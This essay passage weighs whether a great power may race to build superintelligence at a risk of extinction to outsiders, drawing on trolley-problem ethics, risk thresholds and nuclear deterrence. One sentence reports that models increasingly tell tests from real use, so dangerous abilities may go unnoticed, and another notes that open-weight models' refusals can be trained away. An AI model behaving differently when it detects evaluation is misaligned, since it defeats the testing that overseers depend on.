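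Häggström reports a different reason for the 2 per cent, which is that AI might save humanity from other disasters. Aaronson did hope for this, but he did not define the parameter that way. He made the argument more clearly in his follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he estimated a roughly 2 per cent chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

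The hope of averting other disasters is a much better reason to endanger people than curiosity is. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) argued that AI was more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it. If that is right, imposing the risk is more like offering surgery than playing Russian roulette, because it makes people safer overall.

But surgeons also compare an operation with waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity faces a 5 per cent chance of extinction from other causes over fifty years, and that superintelligence would halve it. Building it now at a risk of 1 per cent would lower the total risk to about 3.5 per cent. Suppose also that ten more years of safety work would cut the risk of building it to 0.2 per cent. The other causes would add 1 per cent during those ten years and 2 per cent during the next forty, when superintelligence would have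 halved the rate, so the total would be about 3.2 per cent. In this example, building superintelligence now makes everyone safer than never building it, but building it after ten years makes them safer still. With different figures, building it now could be safer, so anyone who uses this argument to defend a race also has to defend the figures.

A person who accepts a 2 per cent risk of extinction also needs to say how many times they would accept it. Häggström warns that if the risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each rival's models too. If the risks are independent, thirty-five such releases would carry about a 51 per cent chance of extinction (1 − 0.98^35).

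Real releases are not fully independent, because developers could learn from a series of safe ones. Since Aaronson did not propose 2 per cent for each release, his figure makes more sense as a limit on the total risk. Thirty-five equally risky releases could then each carry a risk of about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700, and two rival governments would have to split the limit between them.

### Who would bear the risk and who would benefit

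The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1 per cent risk of human extinction means about 82 million expected deaths. By the population shares given earlier, about 3 million of those would be in the United States, 14 million in China, and the other 65 million elsewhere, mostly in non-participating states.

The 82 million deaths are an average of two outcomes, a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everyone does. Häggström's doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities have less force here, because 1 per cent is also the risk in the taxi, and nobody thinks that is too small to matter. The average may also understate what is at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson objects that expected totals leave no room for extra caution about very large disasters. Extinction would also leave no survivors to rebuild, as they could after a smaller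 disaster.

People in non-participating states might still benefit from the project. For a thirty-year-old woman in Kenya who can expect to live another forty years, a 1 per cent chance of losing those years shortens her life by about five months on average. If superintelligence led to medicines that gave her an extra year, her life expectancy would still rise overall. The benefits could be much larger, and could include protection from a future tyranny or war, so a 1 per cent risk would not necessarily be against her interests.

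But she has reason to doubt that the benefits would reach her. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. She would face the same danger as everyone else even if the medicines were shared unequally. To justify the project to her, a government could promise her a share of its benefits in a form that later governments could not easily cancel.

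The measure also leaves out much of what she cares about. Her children would probably live on if she died in a road accident, but they would die too if the project failed. And she may be able to get the same medicines from a slower, safer project, in which case they do not justify the extra danger of a fast one.

The column on total risk described a hostile power's getting super-powerful AI first as a danger worth avoiding, "especially for Americans". That is probably right, but if avoiding this danger matters more to Americans, it is a weaker justification for putting Kenyans at risk. A Kenyan may well prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but the difference would have to be worth a great deal to her to justify risking her life and her children's lives.

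### Asking the people at risk

Even if the bargain were good for her, the government would usually have to ask her first. A surgeon who operates without asking a patient who could have refused wrongs that patient, even if the operation is sensible.

Medicine gives each patient a veto, but that can't work for every large project. Häggström discusses Hansson's argument that giving each affected person a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people. A single resident could stop a railway or a vaccination campaign, and much of the technological progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. Hansson thinks anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out.

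When people ask who gave AI companies the right to release their models, Aaronson replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars. He is right that inventors of useful things have rarely waited for everyone's permission. But an inventor who expected a 2 per cent chance that the printing press would kill everyone should have asked many people for permission before releasing it.

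Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit large engineering projects. He would replace it with collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. No country has held such an election. He mentions polls suggesting that, at least in the West, most people would like to slow the race to superintelligence.

Collective consent is a reasonable standard within a country. People who lose one vote can win the next, and they can remove the government if the project goes badly. Those remedies don't help anyone the project kills, but even those people had a say. But an American election cannot provide consent for people in Kenya, and neither can a decision by the Chinese leadership.

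A treaty or a vote in an international body would come closer to getting the consent of the people exposed to the risk. But some governments do not represent their people, and one vote per state gives a citizen of a small country far more weight than a citizen of India. These flaws are good reasons for a government that wants to take the risk to seek broad support across regions and political systems, rather than to proceed without asking.

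That government could instead claim hypothetical consent, meaning that people would agree if they thought about it properly. The American political philosopher John Rawls used a well-known version of this idea, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Hansson doubts that it helps with real risks, partly because Rawls assumes that the people choosing have no information about probabilities, while people facing real risks often have some.

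One can still try the exercise with superintelligence. Someone who did not know her nationality would face the same risk of extinction wherever she lived, so she would mainly want to know how the benefits were shared and whether a safer project could provide them. She might agree to the project on good terms, but probably not on terms that favoured the United States and China, since she would have about a four-in-five chance of living in neither.

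Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody can ask the person. Doctors rely on something like it when a patient arrives unconscious. But the United States and China could ask the people of Kenya and Peru through their governments, which have embassies in Washington and Beijing.

### Who may set the limit

If some risk is acceptable but giving everyone a veto is not, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. According to Shrader-Frechette (1998) in *Risk*, the main ethical questions about hazards that people do not choose include who should evaluate the risk and by which rules.

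Other industries already set numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, British practice is to reduce the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

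Koessler and colleagues call limits on acceptable risk "risk thresholds". AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capability threshold does not show how much risk the company has decided to accept. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to choose an acceptable level of risk first and use it to help set their capability thresholds. They advise against basing decisions on risk estimates alone for now, because the estimates are too unreliable.

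The published estimates support this. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) cites an older survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In August 2025 Häggström put it well into double digits. These people were not all answering the same question, and their figures, like Aaronson's 2 per cent, are largely judgements.

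Better testing may not narrow the range soon. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Even the low figures are high by the standards of other industries. If Aaronson's 2 per cent were spread evenly over twenty years, it would come to one in 1,000 a year for each person, ten times the level that Britain calls unacceptable near a nuclear plant. The AI risk may still be acceptable, since people may tolerate more danger for a larger benefit, but a government would have to explain why it deserved an exception to ordinary safety standards.

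Developers are badly placed to grant that exception. Koessler and colleagues warn that once companies have estimated a risk, they have strong incentives to call it acceptable. Fixing a limit in advance helps, but gives companies a reason to produce a low estimate, so somebody else has to check the figures. A government that believes it is racing a rival has the same incentives. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and twelve published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary.

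Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. That is persuasive for dangers that mostly stay within the regulator's country. But an American agency that approved a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be deciding for nearly 7.9 billion foreigners, and a Chinese agency for about 6.8 billion.

States could set a limit together. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, and more than thirty countries and international organisations, including Kenya, have nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. Those experts do not decide policy, but a similar body could at least produce estimates that no single government controls.

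Countries with no AI industry would be deciding how much danger a great power may impose on their own people. The great power would probably object that they should not decide how it defends itself, but they would not have to. If the risk really is small and the benefits are shared, the great power should be able to persuade many of them.

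## Managing an existing danger and starting a new one

A government can justify a risk more easily if it is responding to an existing danger. Engineers, for example, aren't expected to get the consent of everyone in a valley before they shore up a cracked dam. So a great power that wants to build something dangerous has a reason to describe the project as managing a danger that somebody else started, and sometimes that description is accurate.

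An existing danger is one that is already present when a state makes its decision and that would not end if the state simply stopped acting. A new danger will not arise unless someone acts to create it. A sea mine drifting towards a harbour is an existing danger, while a mine that is still a drawing in an engineer's office is a new one. Most of the cases that matter are less tidy, and four tests help to sort them:

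1. Persistence: would the danger continue if the agent stopped acting?
2. Origin: who brought the danger about?
3. Exit: can the agent get out of the situation safely?
4. Baseline: what would the people at risk face if the agent had not acted?

Suppose a former colonial government built the cracked dam. If today's engineers stopped work, the water would still be behind the wall. They have to drain the reservoir slowly, because opening every gate at once would cause the flood they are trying to prevent. The people downstream would face the water whatever the present government did. By all four tests, the government is managing an existing danger. It may even have to put some people at greater risk, for example by sending part of the water down a side valley with fewer houses.

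### When the tests disagree

Suppose a factory has leaked poison over a village for twenty years, and the air would clear within days of its closing. The danger fails the persistence test, although it can look like an existing danger because everyone is used to it. The owner cannot claim to be managing the danger, because the factory keeps producing it.

A pilot over a city endangers the people below only because she chose to fly, but she can't just stop in midair. The exit test allows her to keep flying only for as long as she needs to reach a runway.

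In the earlier example, the firefighter's backfire is a new fire, but it passes the baseline test because the strip would probably have burned anyway. A fire she lit in the next valley would fail that test.

The argument that a danger already exists is also easy to abuse. A state that builds a deadly virus can truthfully say the next day that the virus exists and somebody has to guard it. Guarding it is then management of an existing danger, even though the state created that danger by building the virus. If a government could use the virus's existence to justify having built it, it could turn any new danger into an existing one just by acting quickly. So each decision needs to be judged separately, on the facts at the time it was made.

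Persistence therefore shows whether a danger already exists, while the other tests help to show what the agent may do about it and what the agent owes the people at risk. A state can be managing an existing danger and still be to blame for it.

### Diverting a threat or introducing one

Philosophers have argued about a small-scale version of this distinction for decades, mostly through thought experiments about a runaway trolley. The British philosopher Philippa Foot asked why the driver may steer the trolley away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one, when a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients. Both choices would kill one person and save five.

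Foot's first answer was that the driver must kill either five people or one, while the surgeon must either kill one or let five die. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, objected that a passer-by standing at a switch may also turn the trolley, even though he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. She explained that the passer-by makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, without using means that infringe any serious right of that one person. The surgeon, by contrast, creates a new threat by cutting into a healthy person, rather than redirecting the organ failure that threatens his patients.

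Thomson called the permission to redirect a threat a "distributive exemption" because it lets people better distribute a harm that will happen anyway. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley also redirects a threat, but the exemption doesn't cover it because the push violates his strong right not to be thrown off a bridge.

Thomson's hospital cases are closer to a risky technology. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five convalescents. Someone could hold it up by pumping a support mechanism, but this would release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thinks it is clear that nobody may start pumping. In the other, lethal fumes are already drifting from a building next door towards the room of five, and someone can deflect them towards the room of one. She thinks this is permissible. Both cases weigh five lives against one, and neither rescuer needs the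 victim in order to save the others. They differ because the fumes in the second case were already a threat before the rescuer acted.

These cases also bear on whether being in charge widens what someone may do. The trolley company has made the driver responsible for everyone's safety and the passer-by has no position, but Thomson thinks either may turn the trolley. A position can also remove this permission. In another of her cases, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever go there. She thinks he may not turn the trolley onto a convalescent who came to lunch because of that guarantee, though to her surprise some people disagreed. A great power that has assured smaller states that it is looking after their security resembles the mayor more than the passer-by, at least if those states have relied on the assurance.

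The cases don't fit superintelligence exactly. Thomson's victims are certain to die, and they gain nothing from the rescue. A superintelligence project would expose everyone to a chance of death, including the people it was meant to protect. If the government could show that the project made each of them safer overall, it could defend the project on that ground. It still couldn't claim that it had merely redirected a threat.

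Thomson admitted that she found it unclear why there should be such an exemption, and in 2008 she gave up the view that the passer-by may turn the trolley. Shaver (2011) sets out her new argument in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. In it, the passer-by could also turn the trolley onto himself, though morality does not require him to. If he is unwilling to die for the five, he can't decently make somebody else die for them. If he is willing, the workman on the side track still has not agreed to die, and the passer-by may do nothing instead. Thomson still thought that the driver must turn the trolley, because otherwise he kills five.

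Shaver replies that people who cannot decently regard themselves as entitled to do something may still be right to do it. A president who once dodged the draft may be poorly placed to introduce one, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that Thomson's later view is mistaken.

The charge of hypocrisy has little force against a government that races to build superintelligence, since its own citizens would face the same danger as everyone else. A bigger problem is that the people put at risk haven't consented. If Thomson's later view is right, a bystander may not divert even an existing danger onto people who were safe, though the driver of a runaway trolley must still steer it towards fewer people. If Shaver is right, the bystander may divert the danger, but neither view supports creating a new one.

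### Sustaining a danger is more than allowing it

Foot developed her distinction further in a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*. She argued that people are the agents of a harm if they start or sustain the sequence of events that leads to it, and that they only allow the harm if the sequence started without them and they let it run.

Foot illustrates this with a driver taking a jeep to save five people from the tide. The driver may pass by a sixth person who needs rescuing from something else, because the five would die if he stopped. But he may not run over someone trapped on a narrow road to reach the five. In both cases, one person dies and five live. Foot explains the difference by the rights involved, since interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the philosopher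 Warren Quinn's similar view that doing harm takes much stronger reasons to justify than allowing it.

The runaway trolley seems to be an exception, because turning it interferes with someone who was safe. Foot replies that turning it diverts a fatal sequence rather than starting one. Similarly, she thinks people may divert a flood to an area where it will drown fewer people, but may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more.

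For states, sustaining harm matters just as much as starting or allowing it, though discussions of Foot often concentrate on the latter two. *A Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* notes that on her account people violate rights against interference both by initiating a harmful sequence and by sustaining an existing one. Keeping a nuclear arsenal ready requires crews to stand watch, technicians to replace ageing parts and parliaments to vote the money. A government that does this is sustaining a danger, even if it inherited every missile. It therefore needs the sort of justification required for endangering others, not just the weaker sort that excuses a failure to help. Deterring an attack may justify it, but the age of the weapons is not enough.

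The owner would still be at fault if it walked away. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences (2008)* repeats Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it. A state that left its warheads in unlocked sheds would likewise start a harmful sequence by doing nothing. The persistence and exit tests have to be separate because warheads that would still be dangerous if their guards went home might still be possible to dismantle safely.

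### Is this only a preference for familiar risks?

Suppose two technologies each carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. One has been around since the 1950s, and the other would arrive next year. It seems arbitrary to tolerate the old one and forbid the new one when both carry the same risk. A critic could say that people who distinguish existing dangers from new ones have simply got used to the dangers they grew up with.

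The psychological evidence makes this suspicion reasonable. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

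Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether they think decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. They then need to give a reason for thinking it does, and if they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. People who fear the social effects of making everyone cleverer rarely want to make everyone less clever.

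The same question applies to AI. Someone who opposes systems more capable than today's should be able to say whether the world would be better off with less capable ones. Some critics of AI would answer yes, and they pass the test. Others would say today's systems are useful and only the next ones are too dangerous. They need to explain why the right place to stop happens to be where the industry is now.

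They get some support from Bostrom and Ord, who were discussing an enhancement they assumed to be medically safe, whereas the main dispute here is whether superintelligence would be safe. Bostrom and Ord also accept that someone can pass their test by showing that a change's expected downside outweighs its upside, and they note that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

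Their stronger version, the double reversal test, seems to help the cautious side. In their example, a poison in the water supply dulls everyone's mind, and a permanent gene therapy makes up the loss. When the poison later disappears, everyone becomes cleverer than before. They argue that it would be absurd to put the poison back, so making people cleverer must have been a good idea from the start. But suppose a hardware fault made every AI system less capable, and developers restored the old level by training larger ones. If someone fixed the fault years later, those larger systems would suddenly become more capable than anything anyone had tested. It would not be absurd to hold them back until someone had tested them.

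The first of three more specific reasons for treating a new danger differently is irreversibility. A state that does not build a dangerous system this year can usually build it later, but once the system has spread, it may be impossible to get rid of. This asymmetry does not depend on any attachment to the present. However, an existing danger can also end in something irreversible, such as a nuclear war, and a missed chance to prevent a permanent tyranny would be irreversible too. Irreversibility can therefore also be a reason not to leave an old danger in place.

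Another reason is that a new danger usually comes on top of the old ones. The choice between two equal technologies was misleading because building the new one would not remove the old one. If the two risks were independent, everyone would go from a 1 per cent chance of dying to 1.99 per cent. The number of people newly exposed also matters. A reactor adds a danger for the people who live near it, while a superintelligence would add one for everyone alive. This reason does not apply when the new danger replaces a larger one. People who keep a coal plant whose smoke kills hundreds of them, and reject a reactor that would probably kill none, may well be showing status quo bias.

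The last reason is the option of waiting. In the invented example of the previous section, ten years of safety work cut the risk of building superintelligence by 0.8 percentage points. Each year of delay added 0.05 points of risk, because superintelligence would have reduced other dangers in the meantime. A delay that brings that much extra safety is worthwhile if it lasts less than sixteen years (0.8 ÷ 0.05). People who prefer to wait should therefore be able to say what they are waiting for. If no result could satisfy them, there is again reason to suspect bias.

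These reasons answer the objection when the new danger is large, irreversible and additional to the old ones, and when people are likely to learn something by waiting. They don't excuse complacency about existing dangers, so someone who demands strong evidence before anyone creates a new 1 per cent risk should also look hard for a safe way out of an old one.

A critic might go further and say that Thomson's and Foot's judgements about trolleys are products of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's test can't settle that, since it concerns consequences and they deliberately leave open whether there are other moral constraints. Thomson's uncertainty about her exemption gives the critic some support. But the families in the next valley can complain that they were safe and that the firefighter would be the one to endanger them, and this complaint does not depend on a preference for the way things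 are.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

"AI" covers several different dangers, and a government that talks about all of them at once can use the existing ones to excuse the new ones. The four tests give different results for each:

| | Persistence | Origin | Exit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models already published | Yes, in copies that nobody controls | The developers who published them | None; nobody can recall the copies | The same copies |
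| Models that run only on a developer's servers | Mostly while the developer runs them | The developer | Usually possible, by withdrawing them | Other models of similar ability |
| More capable systems that nobody has trained | No | Whoever trains them | Do not train them | Perhaps a rival's system |
| A rival's programme | Yes, if the rival carries on | The rival, perhaps in response to others | Disputed | Disputed |

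A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone with suitable computers can copy it, run it and train away its refusals. Those copies would still work if every AI company closed tomorrow, so they are an existing danger, like the dam. Unlike the dam's builders, most of the companies that published the weights still exist and can help pay for the precautions.

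A model that runs only on its developer's servers is a mixed case. The developer can switch it off, so in Foot's terms the developer is sustaining whatever danger it poses, much as a state sustains an arsenal. But releasing the model also has effects that nobody can undo. Users keep the code and text it produced for them, competitors learn what is possible, and anyone who has stolen the weights still has a copy.

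Most published estimates put the best open-weight models a few months to about a year behind the best closed ones. They rest largely on benchmark scores, so the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. If the lag stays in that range, an ability that first appears in a closed model at the end of 2026 could, by the end of 2027, be in open-weight models that nobody can recall. Defenders would have the months in between to prepare.

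How quickly followers advance depends partly on the leading developer. They copy methods that the leader has shown to work, and they can train their own models on its models' answers. If the leader slowed down, the followers might well slow down too, so a leader that reasons that the danger is coming anyway may be underestimating what its own next model adds. Next year's open-weight models are still a new danger today, even if they are likely, because somebody has to decide to train and publish each one.

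Systems more capable than today's are the clearest new danger in the table, because nobody has trained them yet and people can avoid the danger by not building them. A model that has been trained but not released is harder to classify. As long as its maker can still delete it, the danger can be avoided safely, so the decision to release it should count as creating a new danger for everyone outside the laboratory. The decision to train it should also count if the system could do harm before its release.

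### The rival's programme

A government in a race would say that the real existing danger is its rival, whose engineers, computers and plan will still be there if the government stops. Whether any particular rival is racing is a question of evidence, but suppose this one is.

One of Thomson's cases fits this claim quite well. A villain announces that he will bring a ceiling down on five people unless somebody sends lethal fumes into another person's room. She thinks nobody may send the fumes. No ceiling threatens the five yet, so there is nothing to divert. If the villain himself counts as the threat, sending the fumes does not turn him towards anyone else. It matters to her argument that it makes no difference whether a threat comes from a person. If the villain had already set a trolley rolling, others would be permitted to turn it.

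On this view, a state may act directly on the rival's programme, for example by negotiating limits on it. Building a second superintelligence is more like starting a new danger.

A defender of the race can reply that superintelligence is a single threat that is coming whoever builds it, and that a careful state would only be steering it. Thomson concedes that ingenious people can construct cases in which it is unclear whether the threat is the same, and this may be such a case. But two systems trained by different people towards different goals could fail separately, so building one does not automatically divert the threat posed by the other.

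A rival's programme can be an existing danger while the proposed response to it is a new one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival has a 50 per cent chance of building a system that carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction. People in other countries then face a 1 per cent risk. If a careful state builds its own system at a risk of 1 per cent and this reliably stops the rival, their total risk is unchanged. If it does not stop the rival, and the risks are independent, their total risk rises to about 1.99 per cent. To make them safer, the careful state would have to build at a risk well under 1 per cent and also prevent the rival from building.

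### Which acts count as management

Managing an existing danger means reducing it, containing it or spreading it more fairly, without starting another of similar size. For AI, this clearly includes security, such as protecting the weights of powerful models from thieves. It also includes defence, such as repairing software before attackers can use an open-weight model to find its flaws, or screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a model's advice on making a pathogen is less useful. Monitoring counts too, such as reporting accidents, looking for misuse or tracking the computing power needed to train a more dangerous system. Any state can do these things, and few people abroad would have cause to complain.

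A defensive AI is a harder case. A government might want to train a much more capable model to protect hospitals and power stations from the models that criminals already have. Something built to protect people can still create a new danger, as the pump that holds up Thomson's ceiling does by giving off fumes. One test is whether the new model would still be dangerous if the criminals' models vanished once it was ready. A narrow tool that finds and repairs faults in a hospital's software would be nearly harmless, but a general system able to attack any network in the world would still be dangerous. Training the general system would therefore create a new danger, even if the government meant to use it only for defence.

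## What the owners of existing nuclear arsenals may and must do

If a responsibility for international order ever permits a state to keep exposing outsiders to a grave risk, the clearest case is keeping the nuclear weapons it already has. A state that suddenly gave them up might make the world more dangerous.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

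### Why keeping the weapons and dropping them are both dangerous

Under nuclear deterrence, a state tries to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, examined the ethics of this in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without a great-power war in the four centuries of the modern state system. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because they let leaders see in advance the ruin that a war would bring. He suggests that the leaders of August 1914 might not have gone to war if they could have seen the ruin of 1918.

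Nuclear deterrence can fail by accident. Nye calls the underlying problem the usability paradox. Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect that a state will use them, on purpose or by accident, but raising that prospect also raises the danger of a catastrophe. Making nuclear war less likely can also make conventional war more likely, because states worry less that the fighting will escalate to nuclear war.

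Disarming unilaterally is also dangerous. Nye argues that it could embolden an aggressor and lead to both communist rule and mass death, in reply to people in the Cold War who said it was better to be "red than dead." Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and allies that had relied on the disarming state's protection might build their own.

People outside the alliances may see the dilemma differently. Rohlfing warns in *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence* that a major exchange between two large nuclear powers could cause a nuclear winter and starve billions of people, many of them far from the fighting. For someone in Peru, this is probably the main danger. If one side disarmed alone, its citizens and allies would be more exposed to threats, but a large exchange might become less likely because only one of the two arsenals would be left. If several former allies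 then built their own weapons, however, the person in Peru might end up in more danger than before. An owner that says disarmament would increase the risk therefore has to show that the risk would rise for people outside the alliances too.

### Nye's conditions

Nye thinks that deterrence is acceptable only on conditions. He takes them from the just war tradition, which looks at the cause, the means and the consequences, and he turns them into five maxims:

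1. Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
2. Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
3. Minimise harm to innocent people.
4. Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
5. Try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

Nye's first maxim of nuclear ethics, that self-defense is a just but limited cause, rules out ideological crusades, but he thinks it allows a state to defend its allies. His last maxim, to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time, affects how the state should defend them. Nye would respond to North Korea's growing arsenal by keeping American troops in South Korea rather than by bringing back tactical nuclear weapons. An attack would endanger the troops too, so the allies have less reason to fear that Washington will abandon them. He would also like the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He thinks it should have done so in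 the 1990s, and that any change now must depend on its effect on the allies.

Some people think no conditions could justify keeping nuclear weapons, because they believe nuclear war is bound to happen eventually if the weapons remain. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued that merely preparing to extinguish the species makes people fully guilty of doing it. Nye answers that this depends on whether war is inevitable.

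The argument that nuclear war is inevitable treats each year like a coin toss. Ten tosses have a 99.9 per cent chance of producing heads at least once. Nye repeats the claim that a 1 per cent chance of war every forty years becomes 99 per cent after eight thousand years. The correct figure is about 87 per cent, but a constant risk does make war almost certain eventually.

Nye replies that people learn, so the risk of war in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened leaders on both sides, which made war less likely in 1963. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin's calculation that if the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year, and each year's risk is 80 per cent of the previous year's, the chance of war for all time is only about 5 per cent.

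This is a good answer to the claim that war is inevitable, but it helps only an owner that keeps reducing the risk. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, war would be more likely than not within seventy years. If the reductions stopped after ten years, the risk would remain at about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent in each later century. The risk can also rise, for example when rivals stop talking. And learning the lesson of 1962 was dangerous, since John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war that year at between one in three and one in two.

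Rohlfing, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, calls the five maxims an excellent framework but argues that deterrence meets none of them. A nuclear defence could bring down states that had nothing to do with the war. Soldiers routinely rehearse launches, much as they would with other weapons. Even an accurate warhead could harm millions of innocent people through fire and fallout. Deterrence was also never designed to prevent accidents, false warnings or computer failures, which she considers equally likely routes to nuclear use.

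Nye could accept much of this as evidence that the owners break the maxims and still think they ought to follow them. Her deeper charge is that deterrence itself prevents them from doing so. Officials have often, though not always, rejected deep cuts, a promise of no first use and longer launch times because each might make the threat less credible. By Nye's figures, the number of warheads fell from a Cold War peak of some fifty thousand to about thirteen thousand in 2023. The United States also retired the Honest John, a nuclear rocket small enough to travel by truck, while continuing to rely on deterrence.

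She also argues that some risk to civilisation would remain even if every owner obeyed every maxim. She demands only that this risk be removed, not all risk. She proposes strict controls on nuclear technology and a legal ban instead. This is hard to fault as a goal, but it doesn't settle what an owner should do this year, when every option carries some risk of the same disaster.

### What other states agreed to

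The five oldest nuclear powers have a legal exemption slightly like the one that lets an ambulance run a red light. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 members by Nye's count. *Nuclear proliferation* (2012), a chapter of *Special Responsibilities*, explains that the treaty recognised some members as nuclear-weapon states, while the others agreed to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons for as long as they remained members.

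In return for agreeing to this, the members without weapons gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament. Under Article VI of the NPT, every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that this includes a duty to bring such negotiations to a conclusion. Malaysia cited the court's finding at an NPT meeting in 2023 and added that the nuclear-weapon states have "a special responsibility to take the lead" (quoted in Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer*, 2024).

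So the owners can point to a real agreement with many of the people they endanger, but it gives them only limited permission. The five already had the weapons when the treaty was drawn up, and a small state could not make them disarm by refusing to sign. Kennedy had predicted as many as twenty nuclear states within a decade, and by signing, a small state could help stop the weapons spreading. Accepting a treaty that limits a danger does not mean approving of the states that created the danger. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so they cannot appeal to the agreement at all.

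Spilman and colleagues also studied how states talked about responsibility at NPT meetings between 2000 and 2023. In 2015 states mostly spoke of responsibilities that all of them share. By 2022 more of them talked about the special responsibilities of the nuclear-weapon states, meaning reducing risks and carrying out Article VI. States without nuclear weapons therefore see a special responsibility in nuclear matters mainly as a duty to disarm.

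In January 2022 the five powers jointly declared that avoiding war with one another and reducing strategic risks were their "foremost responsibilities". Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later, and has since used nuclear threats to try to keep other states from responding.

### Responsible owners and the worry about a pretext

*State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics* (Considine and Souter, 2021) describes the range of views that the scholar William Walker set out in 2010 on what responsible ownership of nuclear weapons would involve. Realists, at one end, think a state's first responsibility is to protect itself and its citizens by deterrence. Cosmopolitans, at the other, think all states have a paramount responsibility to abolish the weapons.

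An intermediate position allows a "nuclear sovereign" to protect its citizens but also imposes much heavier duties. The sovereign must use its weapons with the utmost restraint, politically as well as militarily, and take exceptional care of them. It must also move itself and others towards disarmament by creating conditions in which states can disarm safely, verifiably and without unduly endangering international order.

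That last duty is easy to postpone, because an owner can always say that the conditions do not yet exist. Walker himself worried that states might use the idea partly as "a pretext for not crossing the threshold into disarmament", and compared them to alcoholics who say that their drinking is under control.

One way to test whether a government is using unsafe conditions as a pretext for keeping its nuclear weapons is to ask what would have to change before it reduced them. A sincere government can say how far a rival would have to cut its arsenal first, and it can fund research into verifying that warheads have been destroyed. If a government can't name any conditions, or adds a new one whenever a rival meets the last, it probably doesn't intend to make cuts.

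Owners also choose the kind of responsibility that suits them. As Considine and Souter note, Britain cites having the smallest arsenal of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, China its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, India its record on non-proliferation, and the United States its stewardship and the security of its nuclear material. Each of these can save lives, but a country can guard its warheads perfectly and still plan to keep them forever.

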